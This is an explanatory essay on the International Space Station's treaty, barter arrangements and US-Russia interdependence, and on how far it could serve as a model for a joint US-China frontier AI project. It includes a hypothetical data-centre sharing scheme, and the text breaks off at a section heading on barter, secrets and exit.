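# The International Space Station as a model for great-power cooperation on advanced AI

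## What did the 1998 space station agreement set up, and how does its barter work?

The International Space Station (ISS) is a crewed laboratory in low Earth orbit, which the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments supply and run together. The United States alone had spent almost $75 billion on it by 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Extending the Operational Life of the International Space Station Until 2024* (2014). The station kept working after relations between Washington and Moscow broke down, so some writers on artificial intelligence cite it as evidence that rivals, above all the United States and China, could together build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Making such a system takes a great deal of compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems) and produces model weights,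 the learned numbers that make up the trained model, which are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

How far the comparison holds depends on what the station's partners agreed to do, which was more limited than a fully joint project. Each government paid for its own pieces of the station and traded for much of the rest. The partners never pooled their money or transferred their modules to a common owner.

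### From "friends and allies" to a treaty with Russia

In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan directed NASA to build a permanently crewed space station and invited "friends and allies" to take part. Canada, Japan and member states of the European Space Agency (ESA) accepted. Legal negotiations began in 1986. In *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)*, Ferrazzani and Farand, two ESA officials who watched the negotiations at first hand, recall that the United States first wanted a separate agreement with each government. Its delegation had to travel from capital to capital, asking each government to accept the changes made by the previous one. The other governments found this impractical, and at the end of 1987 the United States agreed to a single text. The governments signed it on 29 September 1988, without the Soviet Union, and it entered into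 force only between the United States and Japan.

Early in 1993 the United States proposed bringing in Russia, which had long experience running its own station, Mir. The 1988 agreement had no clause for admitting new members, so all the governments had to negotiate again. They meant to change only what Russia's arrival made essential, but after fifteen rounds of talks, from April 1994 to December 1996, there were so many changes that the negotiators replaced the whole agreement. Fifteen governments signed the new one, the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA), in Washington on 29 January 1998. Its full text is a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999).

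The IGA could enter into force only once Japan, Russia and the United States had all ratified it. Russia was the last of the three, on 27 March 2001, and the treaty took effect that day for them and Canada. By then people were already living on the station, as the first crew had gone up in October 2000. Verdragenbank's *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, gives 28 June 2005 as the date for most of the European signatories, while Ferrazzani and Farand put Europe's entry in early 2007. By either date, European governments had spent years building hardware on the strength of a one-page arrangement, in which most of the signatories undertook to carry out the IGA as far as their own law allowed until they ratified it. The treaty gave the partnership its rules, but it can hardly have been what got the partners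 to start building.

### Three layers, with NASA in the middle

Two further layers of agreement sit beneath the IGA. Four memoranda of understanding (MOUs), each between NASA and one partner agency (for Japan, the government), set out details such as the management boards and each partner's percentage share of use. Implementing arrangements then spell out how an agency will meet a particular MOU obligation, such as launching another partner's module. The MOUs must conform to the IGA, and the implementing arrangements must conform to both.

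Earlier projects had relied on memoranda between space agencies alone. One was Spacelab, the laboratory Europe built to fly inside the US Space Shuttle. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, the negotiators wanted governments to sign this time because the project would cost each party billions and run for decades. It also raised questions, such as jurisdiction and immigration, that no space agency had the power to settle. The United States concluded the IGA as an executive agreement. This avoided a Senate vote but meant that American negotiators had to keep every clause within existing US law.

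Each of the four MOUs is between NASA and one other agency, so a commitment from one of those agencies to another passes through NASA. Farand (1999), in *Legal Environment for the Exploitation of the International Space Station (ISS)*, notes that it is odd that the boards on which all the agencies sit were set up by bilateral documents. NASA must also be a party to every implementing arrangement, but the other agencies do make deals without it. In 1996, for instance, ESA agreed to deliver a robotic arm for the Russian part of the station. The legal standing of such side deals is uncertain, though Ferrazzani and Farand report that this has caused no insoluble problem in practice.

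### The working rules

Under Article 1 of the IGA, the partners work "under the lead role of the United States for overall management and coordination". Article 7 sets consensus as the goal in the management bodies and leaves it to the MOUs to specify what happens when consensus fails. Each partner runs its own programme and may decide alone on a design question that affects only its own element (a module or other major piece that one partner supplies), unless the agreed programme documents already cover it. Article 1 also includes the phrase "genuine partnership", which the Europeans had pressed for because of their experience with Spacelab, when NASA could impose requirements and ESA lost control of its own schedule and costs. But Ferrazzani and Farand concede that the lead role still allows the United States to impose technical and management specifications on the others, along with the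 cost of meeting them.

The Americans gave more ground on jurisdiction. They first claimed jurisdiction over the entire station, but after months of argument the partners agreed on what is now Article 5. Each partner registers the elements it supplies, and keeps jurisdiction and control over them and over its own nationals aboard. The governments tied each module to a national legal system, much as if it were a piece of territory, rather than write a new body of law for the station. Under Article 6, each partner normally also owns what it supplies. It may transfer an element to another partner after giving notice, but needs the agreement of all the others to transfer one to an outsider. A partner can also own an element it did not build. Russia built Zarya, the first module in orbit, but the United States owned it, according to *Statement of Russell A. Rau* (Rau, 2001), given to the US Congress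 on behalf of NASA's inspector general.

The station is for "peaceful purposes", a phrase the IGA leaves undefined. Under Article 9, the partner that supplies an element decides whether a proposed use of that element is peaceful. Europe can therefore keep another partner's experiment out of the European laboratory, but has no say over what the Americans do in theirs. A partner that supplies common services such as power may not withhold them because it considers a use non-peaceful. The governments thought the rule delicate enough to exchange letters confirming it in 1988 and again in 1998. All the partners must agree before a non-partner state or one of its companies can use a laboratory.

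Under Article 16, the partners waive claims against one another for damage arising from station work, which limits legal disputes over accidents. Each partner must make its contractors and users sign the same waiver. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, intellectual property claims, or claims by injured people and their families. A partner can still sue its own contractors.

Article 19's rules on technical data are more restrictive. A partner must share the data another partner needs to do its part. Data for connecting station elements and keeping them safe normally carry no restrictions. If that work calls for detailed design or manufacturing data, the supplier may mark them as export-controlled or proprietary, and the recipient may then use them only for its station duties. Partners share classified data only if both sides agree. None of these rules requires a state to transfer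 data in breach of its own laws. A partner can thus learn how its module must connect to the adjoining one without learning how to build that module. A partner that withdraws must still protect the data it has received.

For patent law, Article 21 treats an invention made in a module as made in the territory of the state that registered the module. ESA's *International Space Station legal framework* gives the example of Japan's Kibo laboratory, where work legally takes place in Japan. The article does not decide who owns the invention, and the inventor may apply for a patent in any country.

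Article 23 provides for disputes between the partners to be handled by consultation between agencies and, if a partner asks, between governments. If that fails, the parties may go to conciliation, mediation or arbitration, provided they agree on the method. No court has the power to decide the dispute. Canada and the European governments exchanged letters in 1988 saying they were willing to arbitrate, but did not repeat them in 1998. Ferrazzani and Farand wrote in 2014 that decision-making had gone on "without a trace of dispute", though as ESA officials they were hardly neutral.

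Under Article 28 of the IGA, any state may withdraw on one year's written notice, and the partners then try to agree on terms that keep the programme going. Only Canada, which supplies the station's robotic arm, has a specific duty to leave its hardware in working order for the others. It would have to give the United States the drawings, software, spares and tools needed to operate the Canadian elements, and it would be compensated for any transfer of the elements themselves. Russia has no such duty, although Article 1 describes the Russian and American elements together as the station's foundation.

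### Who may use what

A partner earns the right to use the station by supplying part of it. A partner that supplies a laboratory keeps the use of that laboratory, minus a fixed share for the partners whose hardware supports it. Under the MOUs, according to Farand, ESA keeps 51 percent of the experiment space in its Columbus laboratory and Japan keeps 51 percent in its own. Most of the other 49 percent of each goes to NASA, and some goes to Canada in return for its robotic arm.

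Resources that serve the whole non-Russian side, such as communications and crew time, have a separate split. ESA's share is 8.3 percent, and NASA, Japan and Canada divide the remaining 91.7 percent. For crew time, ESA translates its share into about 13 hours a week. (The same ESA page describes the 51 percent of Columbus as something the agency bartered for Shuttle transport. Farand's account, in which the MOUs fix that share and hardware pays for the launch, fits the terms of the launch deal better.)

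Russia is not part of this percentage split. It keeps all the use of its own modules, the other four partners keep all the use of theirs, and the two sides compensate each other only for what crosses the interface between them. Farand notes that this was convenient because nobody had to work out what Russia's contribution was worth as a fraction of the whole station, and the four earlier partners could keep the percentages they had already agreed.

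The partners divide the station's operating costs in the same way. Russia covers the common operating costs for its own elements. The other four partners split theirs in proportion to their shares of resources, so ESA pays 8.3 percent. Each partner also maintains what it supplied. In 1999 Farand expected operating and using the station to take up about 11 percent of ESA's annual budget, with nearly two-thirds of that spent on operations.

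### Paying without money

Under Article 15, each partner bears the cost of its own responsibilities. This obligation depends on each country's budget procedures and on the money being available, and a partner promises only its "best efforts" to obtain the funds. When France signed, it attached a declaration that its part in the common operating costs could not exceed what its national budget allowed. The partners also agree to keep the exchange of money between them to a minimum by doing work for the station or by bartering hardware, services or shares of use. Under Article 9, a partner may barter or sell any part of its share of use on whatever terms the two sides agree.

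ESA distinguishes barter from an ordinary contribution in kind. In a barter, each side receives something it would otherwise have had to provide for itself. Some of ESA's barters were modest. It bought a Super Guppy, an outsized cargo aircraft, from Airbus for NASA in exchange for room for 450 kilograms of experiments on Shuttle flights. It gave Japan a laboratory freezer in exchange for twelve equipment racks. It supplied Russia with the data management system for the Zvezda module and received two sets of docking equipment for ESA's cargo ship.

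The largest exchange concerned ESA's Columbus laboratory. According to *The Columbus programme*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), ESA first planned to launch Columbus on its own Ariane 5 rocket but later shortened the module and moved it to the Shuttle. ESA now needed NASA to launch it. An ESA (1997) press release announced an agreement in principle that March, under which NASA would launch Columbus at no charge and ESA would supply two connecting modules, Nodes 2 and 3, along with freezers and other equipment. ESA was to deliver Node 2 at the end of 1999 and Node 3 about two years later, and Columbus was to fly in late 2002 or early 2003.

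ESA agreed to supply the nodes in exchange for the launch of its laboratory on an American spacecraft, and it passed the job of building them to the Italian space agency. Under ESA's rules, each member state should get back a fair share of the agency's spending as contracts for its industry. Italy was well short of its share, so the work went to Italian factories.

The two agencies signed the full arrangement on 8 October 1997, and then had to amend it twice. NASA had dropped a planned American living module and wanted the nodes to take over some of the module's functions. Under the first amendment, in August 2000, ESA accepted the redesign, and NASA took over the purchase of American-made fittings for Node 3, which ESA had originally agreed to buy. The trade did not balance, but ESA accepted the shortfall because there were signs that the fittings would cost far more than NASA had estimated,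 and it was glad to shed that risk.

NASA then asked for more changes. In return, the second amendment, in July 2002, released ESA from building nine flight-ready refrigerator-freezers for the crew and a spare, and required only a single test unit. To balance the exchange further, ESA agreed to modify the Cupola, which it was supplying under another barter, and NASA gave ESA ten lockers, ten drawers and a fixed credit towards astronaut training. NASA also dropped a claim left over from the Cupola deal, under which ESA had first promised two cupolas but now owed one.

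Columbus reached the station in February 2008, about five years late. Node 3, the last item ESA owed, wasn't ready to ship to Florida until the following year, according to ESA's *The European built Node 3 module is ready to leave Turin* (2009). Under the deal, NASA takes ownership of both nodes.

ESA's accounts of the exchange give no price for the launch of Columbus or for the nodes. DLR's *The European Columbus laboratory* gives a cost of 880 million euros, including test facilities, but this is for the laboratory rather than its launch. The closest figure to a total is in *No Exchange of Funds*, where two ESA staff members, Veldhuyzen and Grifoni, estimated in 1999 that all the agency's station barters together had brought European industry more than 300 million euros of additional work.

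That figure also shows why ESA liked barter, which let its member states pay their own companies instead of sending cash to the United States. Barter also spared the partners a common budget and a common authority to spend it. It fixed prices early, so ESA knew in 1997 what it would owe for a launch years away, at least until NASA began changing the order. Veldhuyzen and Grifoni thought that buying the docking equipment from Russia, rather than bartering for it, would have carried a high risk of price uncertainty because of the country's volatile politics.

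It is hard to check whether a barter is fair. In 2001 Rau warned Congress that barters lack the structure and visibility of contracts that draw on public funds. Rau's office had reviewed a deal with Japan through which NASA meant to obtain an aircraft for emergency medical transport of crew members. It found that NASA had not considered all the reasonable alternatives, and that the plane had no clear link to the crew's medical needs. A wider audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, *Barters on the International Space Station Program* (2002), found that NASA had kept its side of the agreements but had not properly documented its estimates of what the bartered items were worth. The auditors therefore could not tell whether NASA would get adequate value. They also found that NASA had understated its liabilities by as much as $335 million, and might be accounting wrongly for another $1.2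 billion of bartered property. These bookkeeping failures do not prove that either side got a bad deal. But if NASA's own auditors could not value the trades, a suspicious legislature would have little basis for judging them.

Barter also ties each partner to the other's schedule, a risk that ESA acknowledges. After the Shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, every partner faced extra costs and delays for almost three years, and a finished European laboratory would have been useless without an American launch. A partner can also cancel a project outright. ESA had supplied hardware, software and engineers for the X-38, an American test vehicle for a future station lifeboat, expecting this work to lead to a barter over the lifeboat. In August 2002 NASA told ESA it had ended the programme.

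## Why did the United States and Russia keep running the station together?

The four existing partners formally invited Russia to join on 6 December 1993. They wanted Russia partly for its experience on Mir, where two cosmonauts had spent a year from 1987 to 1988. The American record was still 84 days, set in the 1970s by the last crew of Skylab, an early US station.

NASA also hoped to save money. In June 1993 the House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling the station, and the agency told Congress that Russian help would cut the cost by $2 billion. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reported in *Space Station* (June 1994) that the extra investment required for a larger Russian role would use up much of the saving. In a July update, GAO counted at least $1.4 billion in changes to accommodate the Russians and another $400 million because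 Russia would supply less hardware than NASA had expected. That left at most $200 million, and GAO concluded that there were no net savings to spend on speeding up the station.

NASA had wanted Russian hardware in any case. Its summer 1993 design already included a propulsion and guidance module, Soyuz capsules as lifeboats, and docking systems, all of which GAO listed as purchases from Russia.

The third motive was to limit the spread of weapons technology. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills abroad. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, warned in a 1995 report on US–Russian space cooperation that specialists without work at home might take jobs that helped other countries acquire weapons of mass destruction. The United States had also been pressing Russia to drop a sale of rocket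 engine technology to India, and Russia agreed in July 1993, shortly before the two governments announced their station plans.

### What the United States paid

The treaty discourages payments between partners, but Russia received American money from the start. In 1994 NASA signed a $400 million contract with the Russian space agency for astronaut stays on Mir, Shuttle visits and early work on the new station. (This is separate from the $400 million hardware shortfall.) Seven Americans lived on Mir between 1995 and 1998, and the crews dealt with a fire and a collision with a cargo ship during those stays. The United States also owned the Zarya module because it paid roughly $200 million for it.

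Russia still could not pay for its own share. GAO testified in 1997 that Moscow's funding problems would cause an eight-month delay to the Zvezda service module, which was to provide living quarters and control. Costs were also rising on the American side, where the overrun on NASA's main contract had more than tripled in a little over a year, to $291 million. In 1998 NASA paid the Russian agency a further $60 million for storage space and crew time, and the money helped the agency finish Zvezda. The module reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late.

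It is hard to tell whether the money kept engineers at home, because nobody knows how many would have left without it. Congress was not satisfied, and in 2000 it passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which barred most further station payments to Russia unless the president could certify that Russian organisations were not helping Iran with missiles and other weapons. In 2005 Congress had to make an exception so that NASA could buy seats on Soyuz.

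### Who keeps the station in orbit

The station flies about 400 kilometres up, where thin air slows it and lowers its orbit by around two kilometres a month, so engines have to push it back up. Russia has done most of this work with Zvezda's engines and with docked Progress cargo ships, which also deliver the propellant. The Shuttle and a European cargo ship helped while they were in service.

Keeping the station pointed the right way takes equipment from both countries. Four spinning wheels on the American side, called control moment gyroscopes, turn or steady the station using only electricity. When they have absorbed as much turning force as they can, Russian thrusters fire to hold the station while the wheels reset.

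The American side's large solar arrays supply power to the Russian modules, whose own arrays are much smaller. NASA also provides most of the communications and makes sure that every partner's equipment and schedule fit together.

If Russia shut down its engines and stopped sending propellant, the gyroscopes would eventually reach their limit and the solar arrays would no longer point at the sun. The station would sink, probably re-entering within a year or two, and nobody could steer its 420 tonnes away from populated areas. If the United States left, the Russian modules would lose much of their power, and Russian controllers would have to burn propellant to orient the station without the gyroscopes. Neither side could simply undock its segment, because engineers never designed the two to separate and fly independently.

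This mutual dependence was partly a choice, because the United States could have paid to end its reliance on Russian engines but decided it was too expensive. According to GAO's August 1999 audit, *Space Station*, NASA's plan to protect itself in case Russia failed to deliver cost about $1.2 billion. The plan included a backup control module, which the US Naval Research Laboratory built but NASA never flew. Once Zvezda was in orbit, NASA also cancelled a planned American propulsion module because of its cost.

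The arrangement also has dangers. In July 2021 the thrusters of Nauka, a newly docked Russian laboratory, fired by mistake and rotated the station about one and a half times. Controllers used the engines on the Zvezda module and a Progress cargo ship to counter the push until Nauka's thrusters stopped.

### The Soyuz-only years

After the Columbia accident in 2003, Soyuz carried every crew for more than two years. An earlier agreement required Russia to provide this service to NASA until 2006, and after that NASA paid for it. The Shuttle made its last flight in July 2011, and for almost nine years Soyuz was the only way for people to reach the station.

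NASA bought 70 seats from Russia for flights between 2006 and 2020, at a total cost of $3.9 billion, according to NASA's inspector general. With no competitor, Russia raised the price from about $21 million a seat to $86 million, and NASA paid just over $90 million for one last seat in 2020. A seat on Crew Dragon, the capsule SpaceX developed for NASA, costs about $55 million by the inspector general's estimate.

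Relying on one vehicle also put the station at risk. In October 2018 a Soyuz rocket failed two minutes after launch. Its escape system saved the Russian and the American on board. If the investigation had lasted much longer, the partners might have had to leave the station empty.

### Three crises

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. On 2 April, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that the Americans try reaching it with a trampoline, and in May he said that Russia would reject an American request to keep the station running after 2020. NASA kept buying seats on Russian spacecraft, and in September it awarded Boeing and SpaceX contracts worth up to $6.8 billion in total to finish American crew capsules. In February 2015, Russia's space agency decided to stay until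 2024 after all.

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own dead satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The seven people on the station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their capsules. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, condemned the test, but the agency did not suspend any of the station's work. Seven months later, a docked Progress, a Russian cargo ship, fired its engines to move the station away from a fragment of the satellite.

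Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 put far more strain on the partnership. As Washington announced sanctions, Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall on the United States or Europe. He later said that normal relations could return only when the sanctions ended. But operations continued, and on 30 March the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei returned to Earth in a Soyuz with two cosmonauts, as planned.

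On 15 July President Vladimir Putin removed Rogozin, and the two agencies announced a seat exchange the same day. Americans would fly on Soyuz and Russians on American capsules, without either side paying. If either country had to ground its vehicle, there would still be someone on board who could run its side of the station. Frank Rubio flew on a Soyuz that September and Anna Kikina on a Crew Dragon in October. In December Rubio's Soyuz lost its coolant, so NASA prepared a place for him in a docked Crew Dragon in case of an emergency before Russia could send a replacement.

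Eleven days after the seat announcement, the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia would leave after 2024. NASA said it had received no formal notice under the treaty. By September Borisov was saying that Russia would very probably stay until 2028, and Moscow confirmed this in 2023.

The partnership did not prevent the war or protect other joint projects. ESA suspended ExoMars, its Mars rover mission with Russia, three weeks after the invasion and ended the cooperation that July. Roscosmos withdrew its staff from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana, which ended Soyuz launches there. Germany switched off its X-ray telescope on a Russian space observatory.

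### The station in late 2026

On 14 July 2026 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, announced that Russia and the United States would operate the station through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). A year earlier he had spoken of 2028. The office of Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said the two sides had a joint plan to end flights in late 2030. Manturov also saw room to cooperate on lunar missions and wanted to discuss how future national stations could help one another in an emergency, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄第一副总理在拜科努尔与美国国家航空航天局局长就太空合作事宜进行讨论* (2026).

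In November NASA and Roscosmos renewed the seat exchange. Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026) quotes a NASA spokesman as saying that the exchange keeps people on board who are trained for essential maintenance and spacewalks.

The station's hardware is in worse condition than the partnership that runs it. The Russian module Zvezda has had small air leaks for years, and NASA and Roscosmos spent months disagreeing about the cause and the repair. On 5 June 2026, while Russia was trying to fix a crack, the leak doubled to about two pounds of air a day. Reuters' *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station* (2026) reports that NASA ordered five people into a Crew Dragon to prepare for evacuation and let them out about two hours later. One of the five was a cosmonaut who had flown up on that capsule. Roscosmos said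 there was no immediate threat to the crew.

Routine work continues. Russia launched another Progress on 24 November, and in early December the seven people aboard were unpacking nearly nine tons of cargo from two newly arrived ships, according to NASA's *Tons of New Science and Supplies Unpacked and Activated Aboard Station* (2026).

The end date could still change. Moskva 24's *Россия обсуждает с партнерами продление работы МКС до 2032 года* (2026) reported in October that Russia was discussing an extension to 2032 with its partners, and Lenta.ru quoted Bakanov saying the station might come down in 2031 or 2032. NASA had planned to use Russian Progress ships to bring the station down, but in 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a special vehicle for up to $843 million. The United States also depends less on Russian engines than it did, since both Cygnus and Dragon cargo ships have now raised the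 station's orbit.

### Which explanations fit the record?

Technical dependence explains much of the continued cooperation, but the kind of dependence changed. In 2014 NASA could not send anyone to the station without Soyuz. By 2022 Crew Dragon had been flying crews for almost two years and the partnership still held, so the need for Soyuz seats cannot be the whole explanation. In 2022 Russia still provided propulsion for the station in exchange for electricity from the American segment.

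ExoMars depended on Russia too. Its European rover was supposed to launch on a Russian rocket in September 2022 and land on a Russian platform. But ESA could store the rover and look for another way to Mars, with a delay of several years. The station's partners had no such option, because they had people on board and the station, a very large object, would fall if they stopped maintaining it. Dependence seems to have kept the United States and Russia together because a break would have hurt both within months.

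The same comparison weakens the argument that the partners kept the station running because they had already spent so much on it. Europe had a finished rover and had spent more than a billion euros on the programme, but it still broke with Russia. Past spending on the station mattered mainly because it had produced a working laboratory, which both countries wanted to keep using.

Lack of an alternative explains Russia's behaviour best. Borisov threatened to leave in July 2022, then conceded in September that it would be hard to restart crewed flights after a long gap. Russia had no station of its own to go to. The United States has no replacement yet either. NASA (2026) only asked companies for their commercial station plans on 9 October, and the bidders worry about schedule and budget, according to Aviation Week's *Concerns Loom Amid Space Station Successor Program Delay*. NASA also has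 little spare capacity for carrying crews. Boeing's Starliner, the other American crew capsule, left two astronauts on the station for more than nine months after its 2024 test flight, and it will not carry a crew again until 2028, according to Smith (2026) in *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028*. If this explanation is right, cooperation should weaken once either country has somewhere else to go, but neither does yet, so the prediction is untested.

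Russia's wish for prestige is hard to separate from its lack of an alternative, since leaving the station would have halted its human spaceflight programme for years. That wish also caused trouble in July 2022, when Roscosmos published photographs of cosmonauts on the station with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist regions in Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked it. The seat exchange still went ahead later that month.

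Many people in the programme credit the working ties between crews and controllers. The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta took this view in *Модель доверия* (2026), which described the hugs and handshakes that greeted the July crew. These ties helped when Nauka spun the station and when Rubio's capsule leaked, but they are a less convincing explanation for why the governments stayed. European and Russian engineers had worked together on ExoMars for about a decade, and that did not keep that partnership going in 2022. Decades of shared work also failed to settle the argument over Zvezda's cracks.

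The station's low military value made it easier for both governments to keep it out of their disputes. After Crimea, Congress restricted the use of Russian RD-180 engines on rockets that launched American military satellites and paid for a replacement, but NASA kept flying astronauts on Soyuz. Washington was much less willing to depend on Russia's space industry where its defence was at stake. Moscow likewise put its weapons programme ahead of the station in 2021, when it carried out a missile test that endangered its own cosmonauts. Low military value was not enough to save a project, though. ExoMars had almost none, but Europe could do without its Russian partner and ended the cooperation.

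## What would a joint AI project modelled on the station look like?

Writers on AI governance often mention the station but seldom discuss it in detail. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) review 49 proposals for new international AI bodies. They list the station as an example of joint research, alongside CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), the ITER fusion reactor and the Human Genome Project. They report "few sustained critiques" of the joint research model, though that may only have meant that few people had examined it closely by 2023. They also describe an argument that wrongly cites the station as a precedent for including every member of the United Nations in an AI project from the start. The station's membership was always selective, and China has never been a partner.

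*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) names the station, CERN and ITER as the inspirations for a "CERN for AI". It suggests it might be easier to keep frontier AI safe and secure if an international institution did much of the development. Miles Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* mentions the station in one line and then works out a plan based on CERN.

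Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the station as an example of rivals pooling resources when a technology costs more than any one of them can afford. They later compare it to a shared computing cluster for safety research. The cost-sharing example is doubtful, since GAO found that bringing in Russia left the United States with no net savings.

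The more detailed plans tend to draw on precedents other than the station. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, cite CERN and Airbus, and Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, look to the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* draws on a satellite consortium led by the United States. Some plans also avoid the problem of rivalry. Abecassis and colleagues write for countries other than the United States and China, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project built around democracies, though it concedes that China would be less likely to join such a project than one led by the United Nations.

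### Roach's case for a US–China partnership

In May 2026 the economist Stephen Roach made the fullest argument for the station as a model for the United States and China, in *From Russia With Love*. He fears that the United States will lose its scientific lead, and cites an Australian index that ranks China first in 66 of 74 technologies. He would rather the two countries collaborate than have either one dominate.

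Roach credits the station's survival to three features: neither side could operate it alone, crews and controllers worked so closely that they came to think of themselves as one team, and both sides would have lost too much by ending the partnership. Roach wants the same features in joint US–China work on AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion, with shared costs, joint laboratories and more exchanges of people, especially students.

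The project would work through the science and technology agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. The United States and China renewed it for five years in late 2024, but in a weaker form that Roach says leaves out universities, private companies and emerging technologies such as AI. He wants to bring universities and companies back in, protect visiting academics from detention and exit bans, and settle how each country treats the other's data. He also wants "tools of technology interdependence", meaning joint infrastructure, shared datasets and staff whose credentials both countries accept. He objects that the agreement is non-binding and needs renewal every five years, which exposes it to changes in political mood.

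Some of Roach's history is questionable. He writes that after the Shuttle retired, the United States "preferred" to send its astronauts on Soyuz rather than pull out. But NASA had no other way to get them to the station, and it was already paying for American capsules to replace Soyuz. The episode supports Roach's point about what a partner loses by leaving, but it also suggests that a government that depends on a rival will spend heavily to end that dependence.

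He also attributes the decision to stay to sunk costs, but the ExoMars partnership ended despite its sunk costs. He claims that working-level cooperation was free of nationalism, overlooking the separatist flags that cosmonauts displayed on board in July 2022. The partners also did not design all of the mutual dependence; some of it remained because NASA found it too expensive to end.

Roach is right that mutual dependence did much to hold the station together, but he doesn't explain which parts of an AI project would play the role of the Russian engines and American solar arrays. Of the tools he lists, only joint infrastructure could leave each side unable to continue without the other, since staff can go home and both sides can keep copies of a shared dataset.

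Two readers who replied to Roach doubted that the governments would agree at all. One thought China might see itself as pulling ahead and have no reason to help a competitor that was trying to contain it. The other liked the analogy but expected the two countries to separate completely in frontier AI computing while still cooperating in fields such as basic science and public health.

### A joint lab that pools what the station kept apart

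*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2025), contains the most concrete design for a US–China project, though it does not cite the station. They begin by arguing that a race for military AI is dangerous even before anyone wins it, because the country falling behind may attack while it still can. They think disarmament would give up too much, since the models with military uses will also cure diseases and create wealth.

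Goldstein and Salib see a solution in sharing models, since software costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country always gave its best model to the other, neither could gain a decisive advantage. But neither would believe such a promise, because the leading country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to back a joint AI lab that stays ahead of every other lab in the world, so that each side knows it has the best model available.

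The lab would combine a leading American company and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, including their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Both governments would put their AI investment into it. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would also get roughly equal shares of inference compute (the computing power used to run a finished model). A country that could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival would gain little from having the same model.

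This is close to the opposite of the station, whose partners kept their money, staff and hardware under national control. Goldstein and Salib also leave open several matters that the IGA settles, including where the hardware would be, which country's law would apply there and what would happen if one side left.

### One data centre under the station's rules

The closest thing in AI to a station element is a data centre, or a major part of one. In a hypothetical project with invented figures, State A supplies 100,000 AI chips worth $3 billion, and State B supplies a 150-megawatt site worth $1.6 billion and five years of electricity worth $400 million. The $5 billion total is in the range of real projects. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading computing cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion.

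If the two states followed the IGA, A would own the chips, B would own the site, and no joint body would own either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member state. A project that owns no data centres is less likely to gain that much power than a more centralised one.

Legal control would be harder to arrange than on the station. Each supplier's law could apply in its own station modules because they were on nobody's territory, but A's chips would be on B's soil, where B's police could seize them. The agreement could protect the chip halls as treaties protect embassies, but A would still have to trust B to honour it.

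The two states could divide computing time much as the station's partners divide crew time. If 100,000 chips ran all year, they would provide 876 million chip-hours. Suppose repairs and idle periods reduce this to 800 million, and the states reserve half to train a joint model. They would then split the other 400 million chip-hours, and the shared operating costs of, say, $100 million a year, in proportion to what each supplied.

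| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Chips: $3 billion | Site and power: $2 billion |
| Share | 60% | 40% |
| Computing time for its own use, per year | 240 million chip-hours | 160 million chip-hours |
| Shared operating costs, per year | $60 million | $40 million |
| Joint model | A complete copy | A complete copy |

The station's rule on peaceful purposes would need rewriting. Under the existing rule, A could veto B's work on the chips because A supplied them, while B would have to keep supplying power for whatever A was doing. B would presumably insist that each state judge whether its own use of computing time was peaceful.

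A bigger difficulty is that the shares would not stay fair for long. A station module can work for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value in a few years. If A's chips were worth $1 billion by the fourth year and B's site was still worth $1.5 billion, the same formula would cut A's share from 60 percent to 40. A could keep its share by supplying new chips, but staying at the frontier would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the leading cluster would rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028. The partners would have to renegotiate their shares repeatedly, whereas the station's partners could settle theirs in advance.

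A joint project could avoid having to value each state's contribution to the whole by copying the station's arrangement with Russia. Each state would build a complete data centre, keep all of its computing time and compensate the other only for what it received from the other. But each data centre could run alone, so the two would not depend on each other as the two sides of the station do.

Dividing computing time in proportion to contributions would give China a much smaller share than Goldstein and Salib propose. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had AI compute equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and China 231,000. If both countries contributed everything they had, a proportional rule would give China less than 18 percent of the computing time. Goldstein and Salib would give it about half, to preserve the balance of power. The United States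 would then supply most of the lab's computing power in return for a lower risk of war.

### Barter, secrets and exit

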